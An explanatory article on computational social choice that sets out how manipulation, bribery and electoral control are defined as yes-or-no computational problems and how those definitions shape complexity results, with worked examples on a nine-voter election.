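# How computational social choice defines manipulation, bribery and control of elections, and how the definitions shape the complexity results

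## Elections as inputs to a computer, and the idea of complexity as protection

Computational social choice studies voting and other collective decisions using algorithms and complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take to solve. Much of the field deals with attacks on elections. In manipulation, some voters misreport their preferences; in bribery, an outsider changes existing votes within a budget; in control, the organiser adds, deletes or partitions candidates or voters. Researchers define each attack as an exact computational problem and try to prove that it is easy or hard to solve. A small change in the definition can change the result.

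### Elections and voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006), in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, allow any finite number of either, including none, and include the voters' ballots in the input but not their names. A ballot is usually a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. In approval voting, it is a row of 1s and 0s showing whether the voter approves of each candidate. Each ballot is listed separately, so a thousand voters with the same ranking take up a thousand entries. This matters because complexity theory measures effort against the length of the input, which under this convention grows with the number of candidates times the number of voters.

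A voting rule is a function from candidates and votes to a set of winners. The set may hold several candidates, if they tie, or none at all. One small election is enough to show how rules can disagree:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c |
| 3 | b over c over a |
| 2 | c over b over a |

Here are six common rules and what each makes of these nine voters.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
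|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter gives one point to their first choice; most points wins | a wins (a 4, b 3, c 2) |
| Veto | Each voter gives one point to everyone except their last choice; most points wins | b wins (b 9, c 5, a 4) |
| Borda | With m candidates, a first place earns m−1 points, a second place m−2, and so on down to 0; most points wins | b wins (b 12, a 8, c 7) |
| Approval | Each voter approves as many candidates as they like; most approvals wins | Depends on where voters draw the line: b wins if all approve their top two, a if all approve only their favourite |
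| Condorcet | A candidate wins by beating every other candidate in head-to-head majority contests | b wins (5–4 against a, 7–2 against c) |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, those ballots pass to their next choice, and the count repeats until one candidate is left | c drops out, both ballots pass to b, and b beats a 5–4 |

Plurality, veto and Borda are scoring rules, which give each place on the ballot a fixed number of points and never give a lower place more than a higher one. Among the five rules that work from rankings, only plurality elects a, whom five of the nine voters put last. Condorcet's rule has a different weakness, since it may elect nobody. Three voters with the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

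The winner problem for a voting rule is to decide whether a given candidate is a winner of a given election under that rule. Endriss (2023), in *Computational Social Choice 2023*, recommends starting a complexity analysis with this yes-or-no form. A computer can solve the problem quickly by counting for all six rules above, but not for every rule that has been proposed.

### Why no choice of rule stops strategic voting

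Under plurality, a wins, which is the last choice of the two voters who like c best. If both vote for b instead, b wins by five votes to four. If only one does, a and b tie with four votes each, and if the tie-breaking procedure favours b, that single insincere ballot gives the voter their second choice instead of their last.

In *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues recount a Roman senate debate from the year 105, which Pliny the Younger described in a letter. The senators had to choose between acquittal, banishment and death for a group of prisoners. Acquittal, which Pliny favoured, had the most supporters but no majority. A senator on the harsh side then withdrew the death proposal, its supporters switched to banishment, and banishment won. Removing an option from the ballot is a form of control. If the death proposal had stayed on the ballot and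 its supporters had voted for banishment anyway, that would have been manipulation.

One might hope to design a rule that leaves voters no reason to do this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that the hope is vain for every significant rule that makes no use of chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it, concerns rules that always return exactly one winner, with at least three candidates and no restriction on the rankings that voters may hold. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

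1. It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favourite always wins.
2. It is imposing: some candidate cannot win whatever the votes.
3. It is manipulable: for some collection of preferences, some voter gets a better result by misreporting.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule with either of the first two properties, which leaves only rules that can be manipulated. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem that only in trivial games does every player, whatever their preferences, have a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do.

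The conditions matter because removing one may make manipulation impossible. With two candidates, majority voting cannot be manipulated, since a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. Restricting preferences can also prevent manipulation. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that every voter likes candidates less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the rule that elects the median voter's favourite cannot be manipulated and always picks the Condorcet winner. The nine voters above have single-peaked preferences with the candidates in the order a, b, c, and the favourite of the median voter, the fifth along the line, is b. But nobody can force an electorate to have single-peaked preferences. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, throwing out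 ballots that break the pattern would only force the voters who cast them to misreport.

Allowing ties or randomness does little to prevent manipulation. A rule that returns several tied winners can fall outside the theorem, but most elections need a single winner, and breaking ties by any fixed order produces a rule to which the theorem applies. Gibbard showed in 1977 that the only randomised rules safe from manipulation are lotteries over crude rules, in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two candidates can win.

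Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting, though some theorists doubt that it does much harm. If voters desert a candidate they expect to lose, a widely liked candidate may lose only because of that expectation, and the count will not show how popular the candidate was. Well-informed voters also gain influence over the rest, and everyone spends effort on calculation that they could have used elsewhere.

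### The proposal of 1989

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted the theorem but looked for protection in the difficulty of finding a successful insincere ballot, even when one exists. They wanted rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", with a fast procedure for counting the votes but none for working out how to exploit the rules. They compared this with cryptography, where the intended recipient should be able to read a message easily and an eavesdropper should not.

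The definition assumes that the manipulator knows every other ballot before voting. This is deliberately unrealistic, because a rule that resists a fully informed attacker also resists one who has to guess. The manipulator then only has to compute which ballot to cast. Three candidates allow six rankings, ten allow about 3.6 million, and twenty allow more than two billion billion, so trying every ballot soon becomes hopeless. Complexity therefore protects the election only if there is no much faster way to find a ballot that works.

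There is a shortcut for many familiar rules. The manipulator puts the favoured candidate first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If nobody fits at some point, no ballot works. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that, under plurality, Borda and several other rules, this greedy procedure finds a winning ballot whenever one exists. The proof relies on the fact that, under these rules, the candidate with the highest score wins, and what a ballot adds to a candidate's score depends only on which candidates it ranks below that one. The order of those lower candidates makes no difference, so the manipulator can fill one place at a time without going back.

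The greedy procedure fails when the lower places on a ballot affect one another. It works for Copeland's rule, which gives each candidate a point for every head-to-head majority contest won (or, equivalently when no contests are tied, counts wins minus losses). But chess federations used a refinement that breaks ties in Copeland score in favor of the player whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. Under this second-order Copeland rule, swapping two minor candidates near the bottom of a ballot can change how much a rival's victory over one of them adds to the rival's tie-break total. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete, although counting the votes stays easy.

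Few electorates use second-order Copeland, but some countries use STV for public elections. In 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the problem a single voter faces in manipulating STV is also NP-complete. Endriss's intuition for why STV is hard to exploit is that ranking one's favourite first is not always best. Ranking another candidate, y, first may keep y in the race long enough to eliminate z, who would have been a stronger opponent for the favourite later.

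### What "hard" means

The basic object of complexity theory is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question about each of infinitely many instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats the problem as the set of instances whose answer is yes, so the problem of testing whether a number is prime is the set of prime numbers. The winner problem for plurality is the set of all pairs of an election and a candidate in which the candidate wins. This set contains the nine-voter election paired with candidate a, but not the same election paired with b.

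P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists treat these problems as tractable, and they treat problems that need exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, as intractable. For an input of length 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

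The standard example of a problem that appears to lie outside P is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. Take

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Setting y and z to true satisfies all three clauses, so this is a yes-instance. Adding a fourth clause, (not y or not z), makes it a no-instance. If y is true, the last two clauses require z to be both true and false; if y is false, the first two require x to be both true and false. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and despite great effort, nobody has found an algorithm guaranteed to avoid exponential work.

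Checking a proposed assignment, however, takes almost no time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes-instance has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take days to assemble but can be checked at a glance. The class coNP contains the complements of NP problems, those in which every no-instance has a short certificate. Deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is in coNP. One satisfying assignment refutes the claim, but there is no obvious short proof that all 2ⁿ assignments fail. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it without a certificate.

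Theorists compare problems by reduction. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for solving B therefore gives a fast method for solving A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the time the rewriting takes. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently showed that NP-complete problems exist and that SAT is one of them. Since then, a new problem can be proved NP-hard by a single reduction to it from SAT or another problem known to be NP-hard.

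An NP-hardness proof is evidence of difficulty only if P and NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe they do. It describes how the worst-case work grows as instances get larger, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is for any particular election. If the number of candidates is bounded, so is the number of possible rankings, and a single manipulator can try them all in polynomial time whenever the winner can be computed in polynomial time. The hardness of manipulating STV or second-order Copeland therefore depends on letting the number of candidates grow without limit.

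Some voting problems seem to lie above NP, and theorists use oracles to classify them. An oracle for SAT is an imaginary subroutine that answers any satisfiability question in one step. Suppose the problem is to decide, given two formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. Neither a certificate for yes nor a certificate for no is easy to see, but an algorithm with a SAT oracle needs only two calls. P^NP is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with such an oracle. NP^NP is the class of problems whose certificates polynomial-time algorithms can check with the oracle. Brandt and colleagues note that both classes contain all of NP and coNP and that complexity theorists strongly believe them to be larger, though no proof exists.

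### From a formula to an election

The second-order Copeland proof encodes a logical formula in an election. Bartholdi and colleagues began with a restricted form of SAT that is still NP-complete, in which each clause contains three different variables and each variable occurs in four clauses. From such a formula they built a round-robin chess tournament. It has a player for each clause, two players for each variable (one for x, one for "not x"), a player c whose victory is in question, and some extra players to balance the scores. Every game has been played except those between x and "not x".

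They arranged the finished games so that c and all the clause players tie for first place on Copeland score however the last games end. The tie-break therefore decides the winner, and before the last games each clause player trails c by exactly three tie-break points. The only variable players a clause player has beaten are the three that occur in its clause, and it gains a tie-break point for each of them that wins its last game. It draws level with c if all three win, and otherwise c stays ahead. If a loss in the last game is read as "true", c stays ahead of a clause player exactly when the clause contains something true. So c finishes alone in first place exactly when the last games give an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

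The proof translates the chess problem into voting with a set of ballots in which every finished game becomes a majority contest decided by two votes and every open game becomes a tie. One further voter cannot overturn a two-vote margin but can break every tie by ranking x above "not x" or the reverse. A fast method for telling whether that voter can make c win would therefore also solve this form of SAT quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

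### How four papers became a field

Two more papers completed the founding set. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that even determining who won is NP-hard under a rule devised by Lewis Carroll. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, studied an organiser who tampers with the slate of candidates or the electorate; this paper was the last to be published, in 1992. Few people followed up on this work for some years, and Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, compare the early papers to a fire that smouldered for a long time before it flared up. Brandt and colleagues date the start of the field itself to the early 2000s, when computer scientists working on voting, fair division and related problems noticed how much they had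 in common. The name "computational social choice" was first used for a research area in the announcement of a 2006 workshop in Amsterdam. Ten years later the subject had a handbook with thirty-six authors, and Lang, Endriss and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Social Choice at a Glance*, described a community that had grown over two decades from a handful of enthusiasts to hundreds of researchers.

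## The standard definitions of manipulation, bribery and control

Papers in this field define an attack in two parts. The "Given" part lists the input: the candidates, the ballots, a candidate p who matters to the attacker, and any limit on what the attacker may do. The "Question" part is a yes-or-no question about that input, usually whether some permitted action makes p win. Researchers fix the voting rule beforehand, so it is not part of the input. Bribery under plurality and bribery under Borda are therefore separate problems, and they may differ in difficulty.

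The three attacks differ in who acts and what that person may change. The examples of all three use the nine-voter election from the previous section, in which four voters rank a over b over c, three rank b over c over a, and two rank c over b over a. Candidate a wins this election under plurality. The attacker wants b to win, and the rule is plurality unless stated otherwise. An "a-voter" is a voter who ranks a first.

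### Manipulation

The 1989 paper that started the subject had a single manipulator. The usual definition now allows a coalition, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, give it in roughly this form:

*Given:* the candidates, the ballots of the sincere voters, the names of the manipulators, and a candidate p.

*Question:* can the manipulators fill in their ballots so that p wins?

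The manipulators may cast any rankings they like, and the rest of the election stays fixed. The input doesn't include their true preferences, because it matters only that they want p to win. They also act together, so the definition excludes the possibility that a member changes their mind.

If one manipulator joins the nine voters and ranks b first, a and b tie with 4 points each. If two join, b wins by 5 to 4. One manipulator is therefore enough in the co-winner model, where a tie for first place counts as winning, but the coalition needs two in the unique-winner model, where only an untied first place counts. Papers abbreviate the co-winner model as NUW, for "nonunique winner", and the unique-winner model as UW. The co-winner model in effect breaks every tie in favor of p, while the unique-winner model breaks every tie against p.

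The choice between the unique-winner and co-winner models is largely a matter of habit. The 1992 paper on control used the unique-winner model, whereas work on manipulation and bribery mostly uses the co-winner model. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton consider the co-winner model clearly more natural, partly because the unique-winner model in effect builds a tie-breaking decision into the definition. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra agree in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014), but they use the unique-winner model so that they can compare their results with older ones. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) still uses the unique-winner model.

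### Bribery

Bribery entered the field later than the other two attacks, with Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* The basic problem is short:

*Given:* an election, a candidate p, and a whole number k.

*Question:* can an outsider make p win by rewriting at most k ballots?

The briber may pick any voters and rewrite their ballots completely. In this basic version, all bribes cost the same and all votes count equally. Other versions give voters different prices or weights, or make bigger changes to a ballot cost more.

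With k = 1, the briber can turn one a-voter into a b-voter, and b wins outright with 4 points to a's 3. Bribing a c-voter instead produces only a 4–4 tie. So the briber has to decide whom to bribe as well as how they should vote, while a manipulator decides only how to vote. The extra choice can make the problem much harder. Under approval voting, manipulation is trivial because each manipulator approves only of p. The briber would have the bribed voters do the same, but still has to choose which k voters to bribe, and each choice takes approvals away from a different set of rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under approval voting is NP-complete.

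In these definitions, the word "bribery" carries no moral judgement. A bribe is a payment, and voters who take it vote as instructed. A campaign that wants to know the smallest number of voters it has to persuade must do the same calculation.

### Control by adding and deleting

In control, the attacker is the organiser, whom most papers call the chair. The chair decides who may stand and who may vote, but nobody's ranking changes. The input always contains an election and a candidate p. The table shows the other inputs for the four simplest actions.

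| Action | Also given | Question | Effect on the nine-voter election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | A pool of possible extra candidates, whom the voters have already ranked, and a limit k | Can p win if at most k of them join? | If two a-voters prefer newcomer d to everyone, b wins (b 3, a 2, c 2, d 2) |
| Deleting candidates | A limit k | Can p win if at most k others leave? | Without c, b wins 5–4 |
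| Adding voters | A pool of unregistered voters with known ballots, and a limit k | Can p win if at most k of them vote? | With two more b-voters, b wins 5–4 |
| Deleting voters | A limit k | Can p win if at most k voters stay away? | Without two of the a-voters, b wins (b 3, a 2, c 2) |

Adding voters differs from manipulation because the chair cannot change how the added voters vote. If everyone in the pool of voters available to add votes for c, the chair cannot help b win by adding voters.

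*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) matches these actions to ordinary politics. A party that drives its supporters to the polls adds voters. An authority that holds the election on a holiday, or at a place reachable only by car, deletes voters. Somebody who encourages a spoiler to stand adds a candidate. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives a more everyday example, in which a lecturer hands out course evaluations on a day when dissatisfied students are absent.

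In candidate control, each ballot ranks only the candidates still standing. When c leaves the race, the ballot "c over b over a" becomes "b over a", which is why b gains two points. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) describes such ballots as "masked down" to the remaining candidates. Proofs depend on this convention because some results use voting rules that a researcher invented for the purpose, and without masking, such a rule could treat the positions of absent candidates as a hidden message. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton explicitly call this cheating.

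The attacks so far are constructive, meaning that the attacker wants p to win. Each has a destructive version with the same input, in which the attacker wants p not to win. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe introduced destructive control, after Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm had studied destructive manipulation. The definition of destructive control forbids the chair from deleting p, since otherwise a single deletion would always succeed and the problem would be trivial under any rule whose winners are easy to compute.

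### Control by partition

The remaining three control actions turn the election into one with two rounds. The input is an election and p, with no limit k. The question is whether the chair can split the voters or the candidates into two parts so that p wins the final round. One or both parts hold a first-round election, and all voters vote in the final.

| Control action | First round | Who reaches the final |
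|---|---|---|
| Partition of voters | Each part of the electorate votes separately on all the candidates | The survivors from both parts |
| Run-off partition of candidates | All voters vote on one part of the field, and then on the other | The survivors from both parts |
| Partition of candidates | All voters vote on one part of the field; the other part has a bye | The survivors, and everyone who had a bye |

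Suppose the chair sends a and c to a first round and gives b a bye. The three b-voters prefer c to a, so c beats a by 5 to 4. In the final, b beats c by 7 to 2. The chair has used c, the weakest candidate under plurality, to eliminate a, the strongest. But b would also beat a head to head, so b wins the election after any first round between exactly two candidates. b only has to avoid a final with all three candidates, because the five voters who put a last would then split their votes between b and c.

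The same split can produce different winners with and without a bye. For example, suppose c is alone in one part and a and b are in the other. In a run-off partition, c advances unopposed, b beats a by 5 to 4, and b then beats c. In a partition of candidates where a and b have the bye, c again advances unopposed, but all three meet in the final, and a wins.

A first round can end in a tie, so the definition has to say what happens then. If ties promote (TP), all tied winners go on to the final. If ties eliminate (TE), only an untied winner goes on, and a tied first round sends nobody. Ties cannot occur when nine voters choose between two candidates, but they occur easily when the chair splits the voters:

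| First part / second part | First-round result | Final if ties promote | Final if ties eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a-voters / 3 b-voters and 2 c-voters | a / b | b beats a 5–4 | b beats a 5–4 |
| 2 a-voters and 3 b-voters / 2 a-voters and 2 c-voters | b / a and c tie | a wins (a 4, b 3, c 2) | b is alone and wins |
| 2 a-voters and 2 b-voters / 2 a-voters, 1 b-voter and 2 c-voters | a and b tie / a and c tie | a wins (a 4, b 3, c 2) | Nobody is left |

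In the top row, the chair packs all of *a*'s supporters into one district, so *a* can win only that district. In the middle row, the chair creates a tie between *b*'s two rivals, and whether this works depends on the tie-handling rule.

### Forty-four control types

A control type is a control problem with every option specified. Five actions have a single round: deleting candidates, adding voters, deleting voters, and two versions of adding candidates, one with a limit k and one without. Each of the three kinds of partition can use either of two tie-handling rules, which adds six more. The choice between constructive and destructive goals doubles these 11 to 22, and the choice between the two winner models doubles them again to 44.

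*Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) treats these 44 control types as the standard list. Of these, 24 involve partition. Each type has a code name. For example, CC-PV-TE-UW stands for constructive control by partition of voters, under the ties-eliminate rule, in the unique-winner model. DC means "destructive control" at the start of a code and "deleting candidates" in the middle, so DC-DC-UW stands for destructive control by deleting candidates in the unique-winner model.

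The unique-winner model is more demanding than the co-winner model for a constructive attacker, because a tie counts as failure, but less demanding for a destructive attacker, because a tie is enough to stop p from being the sole winner. If one extra b-voter turns up and a and b tie 4–4, an attacker who only wanted to stop a has succeeded in the unique-winner model and failed in the co-winner model.

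Some of the combinations pair a tie-handling rule with a winner model that doesn't suit it. Someone who counts a tie in the final as a victory has little reason to eliminate tied candidates in the first round. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton therefore recommend using ties promote with the co-winner model and ties eliminate with the unique-winner model. Few researchers restrict the list this way, and the three also studied the combinations they advise against, because that is the norm in the field. Some of the 44 named problems also turn out to be the same.

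### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

Researchers can test a voting rule against each type of control in a list like this, using terms from the 1992 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues. A rule is immune to a type of constructive control if the chair's action can never make a candidate win who was not already winning. It is immune to a type of destructive control if the action can never stop a winning candidate from winning. If the action can sometimes work, the rule is susceptible. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide when the action works, and resistant if deciding this is NP-hard.

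Condorcet's rule shows all three under constructive control:

- It is immune to adding candidates. If p is not the Condorcet winner, p fails to beat some rival, and that rival is still there after others have joined.
- It is vulnerable to deleting candidates. The chair has to delete exactly those rivals whom p fails to beat, and only needs to check that there are at most k of them.
- It is resistant to adding voters. A new ballot may help p against some rivals and hurt p against others, and the chair has to find at most k ballots whose combined effect puts p ahead of every rival at once.

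Plurality has nearly the opposite profile. It is vulnerable to deleting voters and to adding voters, since the chair can add as many of p's supporters from the pool as the limit allows. But it is resistant to both adding and deleting candidates.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe derive several cases of immunity from one property, which they call Unique-WARP after an axiom in the theory of choice. A rule has this property if a sole winner always remains the sole winner when other candidates leave. Such a rule is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because if p is the sole winner after the additions, p must also have been the sole winner before them. Condorcet and approval voting have the property. Plurality lacks it, since in the nine-voter example a wins against b and c together but loses to b alone.

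The definition of "resistant" has changed slightly. It originally required the decision problem to be NP-complete, which excluded problems too hard to be in NP. Later papers use a definition that requires only NP-hardness, which is clearly what the term should mean.

Bartholdi and colleagues' original proof that Condorcet's rule is resistant to deleting voters was faulty. It used ballots on which candidates were tied, which their own definition of an election did not permit. Faliszewski and colleagues noticed the error while working on Copeland's rule. They thought the original approach might be impossible to repair, but they proved the result in another way.

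### Accidents of history in the list

The standard list of control types has two versions of adding candidates but only one of everything else, for historical reasons. The 1992 paper set a limit k on deleted candidates, added voters and deleted voters, but let the chair add any number of candidates from the pool. It acknowledged that it could have set a limit there too, but called the exact formalisation partly "a matter of taste" and noted that both versions had the same complexity for the rules it studied. Carleton and colleagues suspect that the paper defined the unlimited version because that was the one it had results for.

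For other rules, the complexity depends on whether the number of added candidates is limited. Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, has variants that differ in what they award for a tied contest. In the variant that Ramon Llull devised in the thirteenth century, both candidates get a full point. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that constructive control by adding candidates is NP-hard under Llull's rule if there is a limit and easy if there is none. The same is true when a tie earns nothing. When a tie earns something in between, such as the usual half point, both versions are NP-hard.

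Under Llull's rule, the chair has a simple method for helping p when there is no limit on how many candidates can be added. The chair ignores every newcomer who would beat p, because such a candidate gives p no points and may give p's rivals some. Each of the other newcomers gives p a full point, and no rival can gain more than that from one arrival. So, as far as the existing rivals are concerned, the chair should add all of them. The only danger is that a newcomer ends up with more points than p, so the chair removes any who does, recounts, and repeats until no newcomer is ahead. The chair has no choice about these removals, because removing other newcomers can never help p catch up. With a limit of k, the method no longer works, because the chair must choose which k newcomers to add.

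Later researchers mostly kept both versions. They kept the unlimited one so that they could compare their results with older papers. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton called it "deprecated" in 2012 but still reported results for it. The list of control types has varied accordingly. Faliszewski and colleagues counted ten constructive types in 2006, before the limited version was added. Bui and colleagues also count ten in 2026, but they include the limited version and drop the unlimited one.

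Rules for handling ties were also added later. According to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, the 1992 paper ignored ties. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe explain more exactly that, in its result on partition of voters under plurality, the paper required the chair to find a partition with no first-round ties. This requirement makes the chair responsible for avoiding ties and doesn't specify what a real election would do if one occurred. The two rules now in use, ties promote and ties eliminate, date from *Anyone but Him*.

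The list also omits control by tie-breaking. When a and b are level on 4 points, an organiser who can choose how to break the tie needs no other power to choose between them. The 1992 paper did not cover this form of control, as *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) points out, and it has never become one of the standard types.

### More realistic partitions

Researchers often cite gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one side, as a motivation for studying partition of voters. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) describes partition of voters as "two-district gerrymandering", while *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* calls the two "remotely related". The second description seems more accurate, because a real district sends its winner to a parliament, whereas a district in the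 standard model only nominates somebody for a final in which the whole electorate votes again.

Erdélyi and colleagues instead complain that the standard definition puts no constraint on how the chair divides people up. It would let the chair split a state of 100 million voters into one district of three people and another containing everyone else. In the candidate version, the chair may put p alone in one part, so that p reaches the final unopposed. They admit that lopsided splits occur, for instance when two parties of very different sizes hold primaries, but consider them a poor model of districting. They propose three alternatives.

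In equipartition, the two parts must be equal in size, or differ by one if the total is odd. The split of the nine voters into four a-voters and five others meets this requirement, so b still wins. But requiring equal sizes can make some obvious strategies fail. Suppose the chair wants p to win under plurality, with ties eliminating, and there are 14 voters, of whom 5 rank p first, 6 rank q first and 3 rank r first. Suppose also that r's supporters prefer q to p. If the chair puts all of p's supporters in one district, it has room for only two other voters, so at least four of q's supporters are in the other district. There q wins, and then beats p in the final. The chair does better to put four p-voters with three q-voters, which leaves one p-voter, three q-voters and three r-voters in the other district. That district is tied and no one advances from it, so p is alone in the final.

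Erdélyi and colleagues found that the standard easy cases for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting remain easy with equal parts, although the algorithms become more complicated. An exception is weakCondorcet, a close relative of Condorcet's rule that elects every candidate who beats or ties each of the others head to head. For this rule, run-off partition with ties promoting goes from easy to NP-complete. Under the standard definition, the chair only has to test the split that puts p alone on one side. If that fails, some rival beats or ties every other candidate, including p, and will survive any split and prevent p from being the sole winner. Requiring equal parts rules out that test, and the problem becomes harder even though the chair has fewer splits to choose from.

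Multipartition, the second proposal, allows k districts instead of two. Under plurality with ties eliminating, the problem remains easy for every fixed k. In partition by groups, certain voters, such as everyone at one address, must stay together. This restriction hinders the chair's algorithms most. Under plurality, adding voters, deleting voters and partitioning voters with ties eliminating are easy in the standard model but become NP-complete with groups. The chair can no longer select p's supporters individually, because each may come with group members who support another candidate.

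Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, turn the problem round. Their starting point is the recent effort in at least twelve American states to redraw congressional districts in favour of one party. A party on the losing side of this may be unable to move any boundary, but it can still decide where its candidates stand. Politicians do switch districts. Lauren Boebert moved within Colorado in 2024 and kept a seat in the House of Representatives, and Kristina Keneally switched to another Australian seat in 2022 and lost. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne call this recampaigning and define it as follows:

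The input consists of several districts, each with its own candidates and voters, and a list of party candidates whom the voters in every district have also ranked.

*Question:* Can the party assign each of its candidates to a district so that they all win and every district that elects one of them has at most ℓ winners?

When ℓ is 1, each district can take at most one of the party's candidates. The party can link a candidate to a district whenever that candidate would be the sole winner there, then look for a set of links that gives every candidate a separate district. Fast algorithms exist for such matching problems, so the problem is easy for any voting rule that allows a quick check of who is the sole winner. When ℓ is 2, the problem is NP-complete even under plurality. Two party candidates can now share a district, and whether both win depends on the pair. The party therefore has to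 match candidates with each other and with districts at the same time, as in three-way matching, a classic NP-complete problem.

The question is stricter than the one a real party faces, since a party would accept losing one race to win five others. But the model treats districts as places that elect their own winners, which partition of voters does not.

### What the definitions take for granted

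All the standard definitions assume that the attacker knows every ballot in advance. For control, this means the chair knows how everyone will vote, including people who have not yet registered. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe point out that this is sometimes roughly true. In a university department, for example, most people know where their colleagues stand after long discussions. They also rely on an argument used for manipulation, that a problem that is hard with full knowledge is still hard without it. This argument applies only to hardness results, because an efficient algorithm that needs every ballot may be useless to a chair who has only an opinion poll.

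The definitions also assume that voters do not react. When the chair removes c, the c-voters still turn out, and vote for b. In a partition, voters vote sincerely in both rounds, even if they can see the chair's plan. Real voters might stay at home in protest or vote strategically in the first round. A model with such reactions would be a game between chair and voters, whereas the standard problems have only one player.

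The standard definitions also assume that the attacker cares about a single candidate. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, argue that this assumption fits parliamentary systems badly, because voters there may care as much about which coalition governs as about how many seats their own party wins. They define a version of control in which the chair adds or deletes parties to influence a coalition's combined number of seats.

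Finally, an election may have no winner. Many economists who study voting exclude this by definition, but computer scientists generally allow it. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton defend allowing it with the example of the American Baseball Hall of Fame, where a player needs the approval of 75 percent of the voting writers. In elections in 1945, 1950 and 1960, nobody reached that mark. Condorcet's rule can also produce no winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Control by partition can do so even under plurality. In the last of the three voter splits above, both districts end in a tie, so if ties eliminate candidates, nobody reaches the final. A destructive attacker then succeeds whichever candidate was the target, while a constructive attacker fails.

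## Why the problems are posed as yes-or-no questions

Knowing that an attack exists does not tell a chair how to carry it out. In the nine-voter election, for example, b can become the sole plurality winner if at most two voters stay away, but the chair still has to work out which two. Every attack therefore has a search version, the task of producing a successful attack or reporting that none exists. Many also have an optimisation version, the task of finding the smallest or cheapest successful attack. Researchers usually define only the decision version, the yes-or-no question of whether a successful attack exists. Bui and colleagues had to write optimisation versions of the standard control problems before they could approximate the smallest attack.

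### Sets and reductions

Complexity theorists define P, NP and the standard reductions for sets. A decision problem is the set of its yes-instances, so these definitions apply to it directly. Researchers can also compare two decision problems by checking whether their sets are equal, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* does for pairs of control types.

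A search problem is more awkward because it may have many correct outputs. In the example, the chair can delete any two of the four a-voters, so there are six correct outputs. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton say that a function solves the search version if it outputs a successful attack for every yes-instance and a fixed signal, such as −1, for every no-instance. The search version is easy if some such function can be computed in polynomial time.

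Search problems also need a different kind of reduction. Hadzilacos (2025) explains in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* that rewriting instances of one problem as instances of another can only relate decision problems. A Turing reduction from A to B is a polynomial-time algorithm that solves A using an oracle for B, and A may have any kind of output. "Search reduces to decision" means that the search version of a problem has a Turing reduction to its decision version.

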